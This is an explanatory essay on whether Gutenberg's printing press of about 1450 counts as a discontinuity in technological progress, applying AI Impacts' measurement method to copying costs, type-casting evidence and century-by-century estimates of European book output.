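# The printing press of 1450 as an early discontinuity in the history of technology

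## The question, and how a discontinuity is measured

The printing press is a machine that presses paper or parchment against an inked surface. European printers were already stamping pages from carved wooden blocks when Johannes Gutenberg of Mainz combined a press with movable type in the mid-fifteenth century. Movable type consists of separate metal letters that a worker sets into a page, prints from, and then takes apart to reuse. Before Gutenberg, most European books were manuscripts, which scribes copied by hand, one at a time. The new technique had taken hold all over Europe within forty years, according to *Start the Presses!*, Hone's review of a recent Gutenberg biography. People often cite the press as an example of a sudden leap in technology, but those who have tried to measure the leap disagree about whether the evidence shows one.

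### Dating the press

A reader of this literature will meet at least three dates for the invention, and each has a different event behind it.

In 1439 Gutenberg, then living in Strasbourg, was sued over a partnership to make mirrors for pilgrims to Aachen. Witnesses also mentioned a second venture, a secret art that involved a press. According to *Gutenberg and his time in data*, a timeline of his life, it is highly probable that he had already tried out parts of the invention by then. The Morgan Library & Museum's *Who was Gutenberg* is more cautious, since the witnesses may simply have been describing how to make mirrors. So 1439 is only a likely date for experiments.

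The evidence for 1450 is better. Gutenberg was back in Mainz by 1448 and borrowing money. Johann Fust, a local moneylender, lent him 800 gulden at six percent and later put the same sum into a joint business, "the work of the books". The two fell out, and a notary's record of November 1455 preserves Fust's claim for the loans plus interest. The interest claimed implies that the borrowing from Fust began in the middle of 1450. *The Gutenberg Bible, 550 Years after Gutenberg* (White, 2018) traces the date to two later recollections, which agree with this evidence. In a chronicle of 1499, an old Cologne printer recalled that Gutenberg invented printing in about 1450, and an abbot heard much the same from Peter Schöffer, Gutenberg's former associate.

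The third date, about 1455, is that of the Latin Bible, the workshop's first substantial product, printed in roughly 160 to 180 copies. The Bible carries no date, so historians rely on a letter of 1455, in which the future Pope Pius II described seeing parts of it on sale in Frankfurt, and on a copy whose decorator wrote 1456 at the end of each volume. The Mainz timeline dates the first offer of unbound sheets slightly earlier, to autumn 1454. The round figure of 1450 therefore marks the start of the business, about four or five years before it had a major book to sell.

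A fourth date for the invention, 1492, is a mistake. It appears in the summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the page that most discussions of the press as a discontinuity rely on, but Gutenberg had died twenty-four years earlier. Further down, the same page dates the invention to around 1439 and quotes two historians who place it in the 1450s. The mistake doesn't affect the calculations, which use estimates of output at 1500 and 1550, but it could spread because people copy summaries.

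### Why anyone measures it

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, so its researchers looked for abrupt jumps in the history of other technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) uses the frequency of past jumps as a starting estimate, which evidence specific to AI can then raise or lower. If advanced AI arrives in a jump, it is arguably more likely to come sooner than forecasters expect, to shift power between people or countries, and to be dangerous. Some scenarios depend on a jump almost by definition. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a single party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

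The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, their figures are only a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump. Printing was among the cases but did not make the final list of ten events behind the large, clear jumps. *Added techprior database* (2020), a table of some fifty technologies by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, lists Gutenberg's press as a "Big" discontinuity. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "discontinuity" means.

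### The calculation

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a point at which some measure of progress moves much further than its past trend predicts. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same advance, minus the years it actually took. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure.

Measuring a discontinuity begins with choosing a metric, and there can be many to choose from. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, the number of injuries to workers, and several more. A machine can greatly change one of these without changing another. For printing, the obvious candidates are the cost of making one copy, the number of books made, and the price buyers paid. AI Impacts would have preferred a metric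 closer to the technology itself, such as pages produced per worker per hour, but had no data for it.

The baseline is the earlier data used to project the expected trend. It needs at least two points before the one being tested, since a single point has no slope. The researchers assume that the trend is either linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage every year, unless it is very clearly something else. In ambiguous cases they lean toward exponential. They calculate the average rate using only the baseline's first and last points.

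Choosing where to start the baseline takes judgement. Suppose a measure stays flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbs steeply. To judge a new value in 1992, a researcher may reasonably measure the past rate from 1967 and ignore the flat years. A baseline from 1900 would give a much slower expected rate and make the 1992 value look far more remarkable. Whether English book prices show a discontinuity depends on this choice.

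The rest is arithmetic. For a linear trend:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (old yearly gain) − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since it took five years, the discontinuity is 95 years.

The subtraction matters more than that example suggests. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the result is 100 − 100 = 0. Catching up with the trend does not count as a discontinuity, however dramatic it looked at the time.

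For an exponential trend the same idea works with doublings in place of units:

size in years = (number of doublings) × (old doubling time) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure has been doubling every 100 years and then rises eightfold in ten years. An eightfold rise is three doublings, which would have taken 300 years at the old rate. Subtracting the ten years that passed gives a discontinuity of 290 years. For falling prices, the same method counts halvings, so a fall to an eighth of the old price is three halvings.

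The assumed curve can greatly change the answer. Suppose that the measure in the last example had gone from 100 to 200 over the previous century, and then jumped to 1,600. If the earlier growth was exponential, the discontinuity is the 290 years calculated above. If it was linear, at one unit a year, the jump of 1,400 units equals 1,400 years of growth, and the discontinuity is 1,390 years. AI Impacts' collection includes a real case, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main researchers, points out in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), that ship sizes had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and that the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

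### Large, robust, or only faster

AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of ten years or less, calls those worth ten to a hundred years moderate, and calls those worth at least a hundred years large. These cut-offs are conventions. Measuring in years makes a large discontinuity easier to reach when the trend is slow, which matters for any claim about 1450 because most trends before the Industrial Revolution were slow. When a measure doubles every hundred years, an abrupt doubling is enough for a large discontinuity. When it doubles every two years, as some measures of computing hardware have, a large discontinuity would take fifty doublings at once, a factor of about a thousand trillion.

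A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend, and not just a point that misses a line through sparse or noisy data. There is no formula for this, and Grace made the judgements in the final list. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, of which 39 were large and only 14 were both large and robust. Older data are usually sparser, so an event in 1450 can more easily count as large than as robust. AI Impacts measured jumps in book production around the time of the press, but did not judge them robust.

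A discontinuity is also different from a change in growth rate, which is a lasting change in how fast a measure improves. Either can happen without the other. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but growth was no faster afterward, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records.

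More often a discontinuity and a change in growth rate come together. Grace noticed, at what she calls a glance, that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The method may explain some of this, because it measures the start of any speed-up against the old, slower rate. After one surprising point the researchers keep the old trend as their best guess, and they begin a new, faster one only at the third point of a run.

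Widely spaced data make this worse. If book production had been doubling every 100 years, and from 1450 it doubled every 40 years with no jump in any year, a historian with a figure for every year would see only a bend in the curve. A historian with figures only for 1450 and 1550 would find two and a half doublings, or 250 years of growth at the old rate. Subtracting the 100 years that passed leaves a 150-year discontinuity, which is large by definition, even though the series never jumped. The actual estimates for European books are 50 or 100 years apart, and AI Impacts accordingly warns that a hundred-year discontinuity in such a series "might mean nothing perceptible at the one-year scale".

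The uncertainty over the date of the press is small by comparison. About sixteen years separate the Strasbourg experiments from the printed Bible, so dating the press to one rather than the other changes the elapsed time by at most that much.

### Two senses of "early"

Calling 1450 an early discontinuity can mean that it came early in history, before the Industrial Revolution (roughly 1750), or that it came early in the life of a technology, at or soon after its first appearance. These senses can differ. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight when they first appeared in 1945, so their discontinuity came early in the life of the technology but late in history. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, built around 2650 BC, is the earliest robust large discontinuity that AI Impacts found. At 62.5 metres, it stood far above the previous record of about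 13 metres. It came early in history, but people had already been putting up structures for thousands of years.

The Djoser case shows that large discontinuities can come early in history, but it is nearly the only early example. Most of the discontinuities in the AI Impacts collection fall after 1800, and Grace suspects that this is partly because earlier records are too poor to support a finding. A solid case from 1450 would therefore be useful.

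The other sense is harder to pin down, because the answer depends on what counts as the technology. AI Impacts excludes a metric's first rise from zero, since any such rise would count as infinitely many years of progress. The number of books printed from metal type in Europe rose from zero in the 1450s, so it can't be used here. The comparison has to use something that existed before and after the press, such as the number of books of all kinds, including manuscripts. But on that measure, the press arrived late in a very old trade. Much of the equipment was also old. The Morgan Library & Museum's *The Invention of Printing* notes that wineries and paper mills already used screw presses, and that paper, a Chinese invention, had cut the cost of manuscripts before anyone in Mainz printed on it. Gutenberg had to work out how to cast and set the type, and how to make an oil-based ink that would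 stick to metal. Sempere starts the history of printing at 1000 BC and so answers "No" in the column for a discontinuity at the beginning of the technology.

Testing whether the press of 1450 was a discontinuity early in history requires records of cost, output and price that go back well before it. To judge whether it came early in the history of printing, we also have to look at China and Korea, where people used movable type long before Gutenberg was born.

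## The cost of a copy: the scribe and the press

A scribe's second copy of a book took as long as the first. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that a copyist produced about 3,000 words of plain text a day, and Our World in Data calculates from this that one Bible took 136 days. That implies a text of only 408,000 words. A complete Latin Bible has about 600,000, so copying one probably took closer to 200 working days, not counting decoration and binding. At that rate, an edition the size of Gutenberg's, about 175 copies, would have taken one scribe more than a century.

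The main medieval attempt to speed up copying was the pecia system, which grew up around universities such as Bologna and Paris in the thirteenth century. A stationer kept an approved master copy of a textbook in unbound sections (*pecia* is Latin for "piece") and hired them out one at a time. A student or scribe copied a section, brought it back and took the next. If the master copy had fifty sections, up to fifty people could copy from it at once, whereas a bound volume would have served one. The system cut the wait for something to copy from but did little to reduce the labour in each copy, because each person still wrote at the same speed.

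### From punch to printed page

Printers had a great deal to do before they could print a page. The Library of Congress's *Just My Type* (2024) describes how workers made type in the centuries of the hand press. To make a punch, a letter cutter hammered a small tool into the tip of a steel bar to form the hollow parts of the letter, such as the inside of an "O", then filed away the outside until the letter stood up in mirror image. A type founder struck the punch into a piece of softer metal, usually copper, leaving a dent called the matrix, in which the letter read the right way round.

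The founder then fixed the matrix at the bottom of a hand mould, a pair of interlocking pieces with a narrow channel between them, and poured in molten metal. When he opened the mould he had a piece of type, with the letter in relief on its end and reversed again. He snapped off the surplus metal for remelting and filed the piece until it lined up with its neighbours. Sliding the two halves of the mould changed the width of the channel, so he could cast a narrow "i" and a wide "m" at the same height.

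Nobody knows Gutenberg's recipe for the metal, but drupa's *Gutenberg's Inventions* reconstructs it from later descriptions as mostly lead, with tin and antimony. This mixture hardens as soon as it enters the mould, so the founder could take out one letter and immediately cast the next. One punch could strike several matrices and one matrix could cast a great many letters, which is why printers valued punches and matrices above the type itself. Gutenberg needed many of both, since his font had about 270 characters, according to the Morgan Library & Museum. It was that large because it included the joined letters and abbreviations that readers expected from a good scribe.

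The Atlas of Early Printing's *Bookmaking* demonstrates the remaining steps on seventeenth-century equipment and suggests that the procedure had changed little since about 1475. A compositor picked letters out of a case and arranged them backwards in a hand-held tray, one line at a time. He tied the finished lines into a page, set the page in a metal frame and packed the gaps with wood and metal so that nothing would shift. Pressmen dabbed the type with oil-based ink from leather-covered balls, laid a dampened sheet over it, and pulled a bar that pressed a flat plate down on the paper. After the last copy, workers sorted the letters back into their cases for reuse.

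### What a printer paid before selling anything

A printer could use the same punches and matrices for years, on any number of titles. He paid for typesetting once per edition. With each further copy he paid only for paper, ink and a few pulls of the press. So for one edition:

cost per copy = (set-up cost ÷ number of copies) + cost of one more copy

For a scribe there was almost nothing to put in the brackets, and the whole cost recurred every time.

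The printers of the Gutenberg Bible learned about the costs of printing as they worked. They went from 40 lines per page to 42, which saved paper and presswork, and stopped printing headings in red because a second colour took too much time. The University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible* describes four compositors working at once on different parts of the text. Eleven quires (gatherings of folded sheets) into the job, the printers decided to make more copies and had to print the first eleven again. Because the workshop reused its type, it had to pay to have those quires typeset twice.

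Set-up costs also changed who could make books. According to Bibliopolis' *Financing, print-runs and prices*, printing tied up capital for a long time before any return, so printers formed partnerships, sometimes for a single title, or found a patron to pay for the edition. Johann Fust paid Gutenberg 1,600 gulden in two payments. The money went on equipment and large quantities of paper, vellum and ink, according to Bridwell Library's *Gutenberg, Fust, and Schoeffer*. Andrew Pettegree, quoted in History of Information's *Gutenberg Prints the 42-Line Bible*, estimates that a master craftsman in Mainz earned 20 to 30 gulden a year, so Fust's stake was worth at least fifty years of a craftsman's income.

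### The 341-fold figure

The best-known estimate of how much printing reduced the cost of a copy comes from Florence. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein reports that in 1483 the Ripoli press charged three florins per quinterno, a gathering of five folded sheets, to set up and print Marsilio Ficino's Latin translation of Plato. She says a scribe might have charged one florin per quinterno. The press's fee covered 1,025 copies, while the scribe's would have covered one. Dividing 1,025 by three gives a little over 341, so Our World in Data states that the cost per book fell 341 times.

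The Ripoli press existed, and the order is well documented. Ripoli was a convent whose nuns set type, and its account book survives. History of Information's *The First Edition of Plato's Opera* dates the contract for the 1,025 copies to 25 January 1484. A date of 1483 probably refers to the same month, since Florentines began their new year in late March and would have called it January 1483. The evidence for the scribe's florin is weaker, because "might have charged" is Eisenstein's estimate of a going rate, not a bill for this job.

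The ratio also depends almost entirely on the number of copies. At three florins for the print run and one for each scribal copy, it is the number of copies divided by three. The table applies the Ripoli charge to the print runs that Bibliopolis gives for several early editions, and to two round numbers.

| Edition | Copies | Florins per copy, per quinterno | Times cheaper than the scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
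| Break-even | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A short run | 100 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Gutenberg Bible, about 1455 | about 175 | 0.017 | 58 |
| First printers in Italy, 1465–71 | 275–300 | 0.010–0.011 | 92–100 |
| Ripoli Plato, 1484 | 1,025 | 0.003 | 341 |
| Nuremberg Chronicle (Latin), 1493 | about 1,500 | 0.002 | 500 |

These prices are hypothetical. The Ripoli press would presumably have charged less than three florins to print 100 copies, since much of its work lay in pulling the sheets, and more than three to print 1,500. The table therefore probably understates the press's advantage slightly for short runs and overstates it for the longest, but the pattern holds. The 341-fold figure reflects the size of the order as well as the effect of the machine, and a printer could take large orders only when enough people wanted the same book.

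### What the three florins bought

Eisenstein describes the charge as being for "setting up and printing" and doesn't mention paper. At five sheets a copy, each quinterno of the Plato took more than 5,000 sheets. If the two patrons who financed the edition supplied the paper separately, the comparison covers only the work of writing or printing the text.

Leaving out the paper greatly overstates the press's cost advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that the paper for one quinterno cost a twentieth of a florin per copy for scribe and printer alike. The scribe's copy then costs 1.05 florins and the printed one about 0.053, and the ratio drops from 341 to just under 20. No print run could raise it above 21. With paper at a tenth of a florin, the ratio is about 11.

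Printing on parchment would have saved relatively little. According to the online essay *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, which draws on the historian Fernand Braudel, a 150-page book took the skins of twelve sheep, which cost far more than the writing. If the skins cost three times as much, a scribe's quinterno would cost four florins and a printed one just over three, a saving of about a quarter. The essay concludes that movable type had to wait for cheap paper. One reader replied that the obstacle was the type, which was expensive to make and wore out quickly until Gutenberg began casting it in a hand mould. Both explanations can be right, because a printer needed both the set-up cost and the cost of each further copy to fall.

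AI Impacts' page on book production explains the fall in English book prices by saying that labour was the main cost of a book and that labour costs fell sharply, by one estimate 341-fold. The claim that labour was the main cost comes from Clark, who includes the work of making paper and parchment. The press saved the copyist's labour but not the papermaker's. Clark's own measure of productivity, based on English wages and book prices, rises only about 20-fold over two centuries.

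A buyer's price also included costs that the press did not reduce. The Mainz workshop sold the Bible as unbound sheets, and someone else had to add the coloured headings and initials by hand and then bind it. Sellers also had to cover the cost of carrying books to distant customers and of copies that never sold. Pettegree gives the price of the Gutenberg Bible as about 20 gulden on paper and 50 on vellum, and a popular essay from the University of Houston puts a fine manuscript book at around 80. By those figures a paper copy was about four times cheaper than a manuscript, whereas the Ripoli charge would suggest that copying had become 58 times cheaper. The comparison is rough, and the Houston essay gives the 20 gulden as the cost of printing a paper copy, not its price. Both accounts can't be right unless Gutenberg planned to make no profit on the paper copies, which were most of his edition.

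### The measure nobody has

Counting output directly, as pages per worker per hour, would avoid these problems because it leaves out the price of paper, the printer's profit and the value of a florin. The figure would still depend on the print run, because the compositor's hours are spread over all the copies, but a researcher could state the run and compare figures on the same basis. AI Impacts lacked a series of such figures, which would have let it compare the press with earlier improvements such as the pecia system.

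Historians may be able to recover one or two points on such a series. The Ripoli account book, which records paper supplies, presswork and expenses from 1476 to 1484, is the earliest document that lets them reconstruct the daily running of a press. Clark's figure of 3,000 words a day would serve for the scribes, but one figure is not enough for a baseline.

Suppose the cost of copying had been halving every hundred years before Gutenberg. A 341-fold fall would then equal 8.4 halvings, or 840 years of progress. Subtracting the 33 years between 1450 and 1483 leaves a discontinuity of roughly 810 years. A 20-fold fall would still give about 400. On this assumption, any fall of more than 2.5-fold would be a large discontinuity, so the doubts about paper and print runs would hardly affect the conclusion. If scribes had not been getting any faster, the earlier trend would be flat and the calculated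 discontinuity would be infinite. The drop in copying cost is therefore very probably large by AI Impacts' definition, but it can't be robust, because nobody has established the earlier trend.

### How much of it was new in 1450

Some of the change in costs came before Gutenberg. Carving a page into wood was expensive, but a European block printer could then make further copies for little more than the price of ink and paper. Each block could print only its own page, so a long book needed hundreds of blocks, none of which could be used for the next title. Once the printer had paid for a font, movable type made each new page much cheaper to prepare.

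It is uncertain whether Gutenberg cast his type from permanent matrices, as the usual account holds. In 2001 Paul Needham, librarian of the Scheide Library at Princeton, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a recent physics graduate, announced that he probably had not. Letters cast from one matrix should match in print, apart from smudges and wear. The two men photographed Gutenberg's early printing at high resolution, compared the letters by computer, and found too much variety. According to Agata and Agata, in *Analysis of the Gutenberg 42-line Bible types aided by type-image recognition*, the lower-case "i" alone fell into hundreds of groups in the typeface thought to be his first. Princeton University's *Gutenberg's role reviewed* (2001) reports that Needham and Agüera y Arcas suggested he cast letters in sand moulds that he had to break to get the letters out. They also proposed that he built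 up each letter in the sand from several simple strokes.

PrintWeek's *Gutenberg put in doubt again via BBC2 show* reported the objection that the irregularities might come from the age of the books. Age does not easily explain why the same odd shapes recur on other pages. Old paper would have to distort a letter in exactly the same way each time, whereas reusing a piece of odd-shaped type would naturally repeat the shape.

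Later work on the Bible supports part of the theory. Alabert and Rangel (2010), in *Classifying the typefaces of the Gutenberg 42-line bible*, compared ten examples of "i" and 21 of "a" from a single page. Because the whole page went through the press at once, each letter must have come from a different piece of type. The shapes fell into distinct groups, so Alabert and Rangel concluded that the founder had used more than one matrix per letter. Their sample was small, and they measured it from a microfilm. Agata and Agata used a much larger sample, about 120,000 letters on 46 pages of the copy at Keio University in Japan, and measured the gap between a letter and the abbreviation stroke above it. The gap varied less on the early 40-line pages than on the later 42-line ones, which may mean that the workshop added matrices during the job.

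The claim that Gutenberg used several matrices per letter is weaker than the claim that he used temporary ones, because a founder could strike three or four copper matrices for the same letter and still mass-produce type in the conventional way. The case for temporary matrices, made of sand or something like it, rests mainly on the hundreds of shapes in the earliest typeface, and few researchers have followed that up. University of Utah's *What is the earliest book printed from cast-metal moveable type?* treats Gutenberg's casting method as an open question.

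If Needham and Agüera y Arcas are right, type was more expensive in the 1450s than it later became, but the economics of the edition were much the same, since a letter cast in sand can print thousands of sheets like any other. Their finding matters more for how sudden the invention was. Agüera y Arcas points out in *Uncovering the origins of printing* that people have often treated printing as an exception to the rule that technology advances in small steps. He thinks instead that Gutenberg was the first of a series of European experimenters who developed typography over several decades. The *Catholicon*, a Latin encyclopedia printed in Mainz in the 1460s, is consistent with that view. Typefoundry (2007) notes that its copies are on different stocks of paper, with small changes to the text, as if the printer had reprinted it from essentially the same setting of type. One guess is that he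 had threaded or wired the letters together, which would have let him reprint the book without paying to set it again.

Alabert and Rangel cite evidence that casting type with punch, matrix and mould was well established by 1470. The Ripoli press took its order for the Plato around 1484, nearly thirty years after the Gutenberg Bible, so part of the 341-fold fall in the cost of a copy may be due to Gutenberg's successors.

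## Books produced in Western Europe, century by century

Cheaper copying does not prove that Europeans made more books, since printers could still have found few buyers. For output, AI Impacts relied on *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), in which Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated how many books Western Europe produced in each century from the sixth to the eighteenth. Nobody kept such totals at the time, so they worked backwards from surviving books and catalogues.

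### From surviving manuscripts to manuscripts copied

For manuscripts, they started from a sample of surviving manuscripts, sorted by place and century of origin. They adjusted the counts because the sample over-represents some regions and periods and under-represents others, then scaled them up to allow for lost manuscripts. Buringh put the losses at roughly 25 to 40 percent per century, relying heavily on evidence from the United Kingdom.

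If 25 percent of the remaining manuscripts were lost each century, each surviving fourteenth-century manuscript would represent about 6.5 originals. At 40 percent, it would represent about 28. For a sixth-century manuscript, the multipliers are about 65 and 1,650, so the earliest figures depend heavily on the loss rate.

The scale of the losses is plausible. Manuscript scholars applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many rare species they have missed, and concluded that more than 90 percent of the manuscripts containing medieval tales have been lost, as Medievalists.net reported in *medieval manuscripts have been lost* (2022). Buringh's rates imply that 85 to 96 percent of fourteenth-century manuscripts are lost. It is harder to establish whether the losses were steady. According to *The Destruction of Medieval Manuscripts in England*, scholars disagree about which kinds of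 manuscript suffered most and when most of the destruction happened. *History in Flames* has a chapter critiquing such calculations, and AI Impacts calls the manuscript estimates "extremely non-robust" because they involve so many corrections.

### From printed titles to printed copies

Buringh and Van Zanden estimated the number of printed books by counting titles and multiplying by an assumed average print run. *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (Baten and van Zanden, 2008) describes the sources for the titles, which include the lists of the Leipzig and Frankfurt book fairs and a catalogue of everything known to have been printed in Western Europe before 1501. A new edition of an old work counts as a new title, but an identical reprint does not.

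The print runs are the weaker part of the estimate. The two historians assumed that the average edition grew from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500, and then more slowly to 1,000 by 1800. Actual runs varied widely. Gutenberg printed fewer than 200 copies of his Bible, but *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries* (Needham 2015) shows from a contract of 1477 that Peter Schöffer printed 400 copies of a canon-law text in 1473.

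Even the printers' own statements can be unreliable. Sweynheym and Pannartz, the first printers in Italy, told the pope in 1472 that they had printed 33 editions of 275 copies each. Other accounts from the time put two of their editions at 200 copies.

*A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* collects more than 250 print runs documented in contracts, prefaces and similar sources. The average run is just under 600 copies overall, rising from 275–300 in the years up to 1472 to more than 870 in the 1490s. The census warns against applying these averages to all books. The sample covers barely one percent of fifteenth-century editions, and many records survive because a church or government had ordered a large job.

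The historian Uwe Neddermeyer earlier tried to count both manuscripts and printed books in *Von der Handschrift zum gedruckten Buch* (1998, "From manuscript to printed book"). His list of print runs has the same bias. Research Fragments' *Graphing Neddermeyer* (2013) notes that the editions on it survive in an average of 40 copies each, compared with 14.4 for all fifteenth-century editions. The census compiler found that only about 130 of the entries were true print runs and that several dozen others were speculative or spurious.

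The documented print runs are probably larger than normal, so lower assumptions like those of Buringh and Van Zanden are reasonable. They put fifteenth-century printing at 12.6 million copies and regard their totals as low estimates. Other estimates range from eight million to more than twenty million, and Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* gives 17 million.

### Thirteen centuries of books

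The table shows their results, which Tentotwo's Wikimedia chart *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (2011) reproduces from the paper. The exact digits come from the multiplication, and the totals are not known that precisely.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books | Total compared with the previous century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 13,552 | | |
| 7th | 10,639 | | × 0.8 |
| 8th | 43,702 | | × 4.1 |
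| 9th | 201,742 | | × 4.6 |
| 10th | 135,637 | | × 0.7 |
| 11th | 212,030 | | × 1.6 |
| 12th | 768,721 | | × 3.6 |
| 13th | 1,761,951 | | × 2.3 |
| 14th | 2,746,951 | | × 1.6 |
| 15th | 4,999,161 | 12,589,000 | × 6.4 |
| 16th | | 217,444,000 | × 12.4 |
| 17th | | 531,941,000 | × 2.4 |
| 18th | | 983,874,000 | × 1.8 |

The figures exclude Russia and south-eastern Europe. According to the notes to a companion chart by Tentotwo, they also exclude single deeds and charters, and printed items of fewer than fifty pages. The page limit matters because early printers produced a great deal of short material. The census of print runs lists one Spanish monastery that ordered 7,291 copies of books from its printer between February 1499 and November 1500, along with about 190,000 single-sheet indulgences.

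### The sum for 1500

AI Impacts dates each century's output to the last year of that century, so the fifteenth century's output is the value for 1500. Its baseline runs from the sixth century (600) to the fourteenth (1400). Over those 800 years, output per century grew from about 13,600 books to 2.75 million, a factor of about 200. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 104 years.

Western Europe produced 17.6 million books in the fifteenth century, counting both manuscripts and printed books, which is 6.4 times the fourteenth-century figure. At the earlier growth rate, that increase of 2.7 doublings would have taken 280 years. It took 100 years, so the discontinuity is 180 years, which is large by AI Impacts' definition.

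By the same procedure, AI Impacts calculates other discontinuities of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300 and 138 in 1550. Two of the three large discontinuities up to 1500 came before anyone in Europe had printed a book. The one in 900 is not much smaller than the one in 1500, and output fell by a third in the century after it.

This is the main reason the researchers did not judge the 1500 result robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. They found it somewhat surprising, but jumps equal to a century of progress seem to be common in this series from the beginning. Before printing, the change from one century to the next ranged from a fall of a third to a rise of 4.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the fifteenth-century rise lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the eight earlier changes. That is unusual, but eight changes are too few to rule out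 chance.

Buringh and Van Zanden found that the numbers of universities and monasteries, together with urbanisation, explain almost 60 percent of the medieval variation in books produced per person. Monasteries mattered most in the early centuries, and universities and lay readers later. A "year of progress" in this series is therefore mostly a year's growth in the institutions that wanted books, so the 180-year figure mostly compares the press with the spread of monasteries, universities and towns rather than with earlier improvements in how people made books. Some of the remaining variation may reflect better technique. Buringh and Van Zanden mention the pecia system, and they cite an argument by the economists Blum and Dudley that a standardised Latin, introduced around 800, made writing more efficient.

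### Changing the baseline and the inputs

The 104-year doubling time is an average over eight centuries in which growth was very uneven. From the thirteenth century to the fourteenth, the last before printing, output rose by 56 percent, a rate that would double it every 156 years. Measured against that slower trend, fifteenth-century output was about 318 years ahead. But the Black Death reduced the population from 1347 onward, so a baseline taken from the fourteenth century alone probably exaggerates the effect of the press.

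If the baseline starts in the eleventh century, output was doubling every 81 years and the discontinuity shrinks to 117 years. Every other starting century gives a result between 117 and 318 years. All of these are large, so the conclusion does not depend on where the baseline begins, as long as it consists of whole centuries.

Errors in the manuscript estimates change the result by a similar amount. Suppose the estimates assume that a third of all manuscripts were lost every century. If the true rate was a quarter, the early totals are too high, growth was faster, and the doubling time falls to about 89 years. If the true rate was 40 percent, the doubling time rises to about 124 years. With the fifteenth-century rise unchanged, the discontinuity would be about 140 years in the first case and 230 in the second.

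Uncertainty about print runs has much the same effect. With eight million printed copies the discontinuity is about 134 years, and with twenty million it is about 233. Because the method counts doublings, a total two and a half times as high adds only about a century.

Scribes produced five million manuscripts in the fifteenth century, 1.8 times as many as in the fourteenth. At the earlier rate of growth, they would have produced 5.3 million. Without printed books, fifteenth-century output would have been about ten years behind the trend, so the press accounts for the entire 180-year discontinuity.

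### Books per year

Century totals obscure how quickly output rose, because printers worked only in the second half of the fifteenth century. If they produced 12.6 million copies between 1454 and 1500, they averaged about 268,000 a year. Assuming for simplicity that scribes produced a steady 50,000 manuscripts a year throughout the century, total output rose from 50,000 books a year before 1454 to an average of 318,000 a year afterwards. This is again a 6.4-fold rise, but the midpoints of the two periods are only fifty years apart, which increases the discontinuity to about 225 years.

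The average for 1454 to 1500 is misleading too, because most of the printing came late. History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* quotes Paul Needham's counts of surviving editions. European printers issued between 325 and 350 of them from the early 1450s through 1469, more than 400 in 1470–71, and nearly 800 in 1472–73. More than 28,000 fifteenth-century editions survive, so only about one in eighteen had appeared by the end of 1473.

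At 250 copies per edition, a rough estimate for the period, printers made about 5,000 copies a year up to 1469, a tenth of what scribes were producing on the assumption above. Printers then made about 50,000 copies a year in 1470 and 1471, and 100,000 a year in 1472 and 1473. So the press made almost no difference to the number of books in Europe for nearly twenty years after its invention. If there was a sudden change in output, it came around 1470.

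### The boom in hand copying before 1450

Scribes did not work at a steady rate, which weakens the case for a discontinuity. Neddermeyer argued that the decisive changes began well before Gutenberg, drawing on the holdings of 1,367 libraries and about 25,000 dated manuscripts, 18,000 of them from the Holy Roman Empire. According to a review in *Zeitschrift für Ostmitteleuropa-Forschung*, he shows that the growing use of writing had already brought fundamental change in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, as townspeople began to read and to keep small private libraries. Other historians have criticised both his data and his methods.

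The best evidence for the decades around 1450 is Needham's count of manuscripts that the scribe dated. About 10,400 dated manuscripts from the fifteenth century are known, and History of Information gives the number for each five-year period from 1426 to 1490. If dated manuscripts were always the same share of the total, each one represents about 480 of the five million manuscripts in the table above, and we can estimate how many manuscripts scribes copied each year.

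| Years | Dated manuscripts | Implied number of all manuscripts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1426–30 | 361 | 35,000 |
| 1436–40 | 583 | 56,000 |
| 1446–50 | 688 | 66,000 |
| 1456–60 | 949 | 91,000 |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 | 100,000 |
| 1476–80 | 531 | 51,000 |
| 1486–90 | 309 | 30,000 |

Hand copying nearly doubled in the twenty years before 1450 and kept growing until printers began to publish in quantity, when it collapsed. Needham sees this as strong evidence that printing caused the collapse, since printed copies of the most popular texts were cheaper than commissioned manuscripts and generally easy to read.

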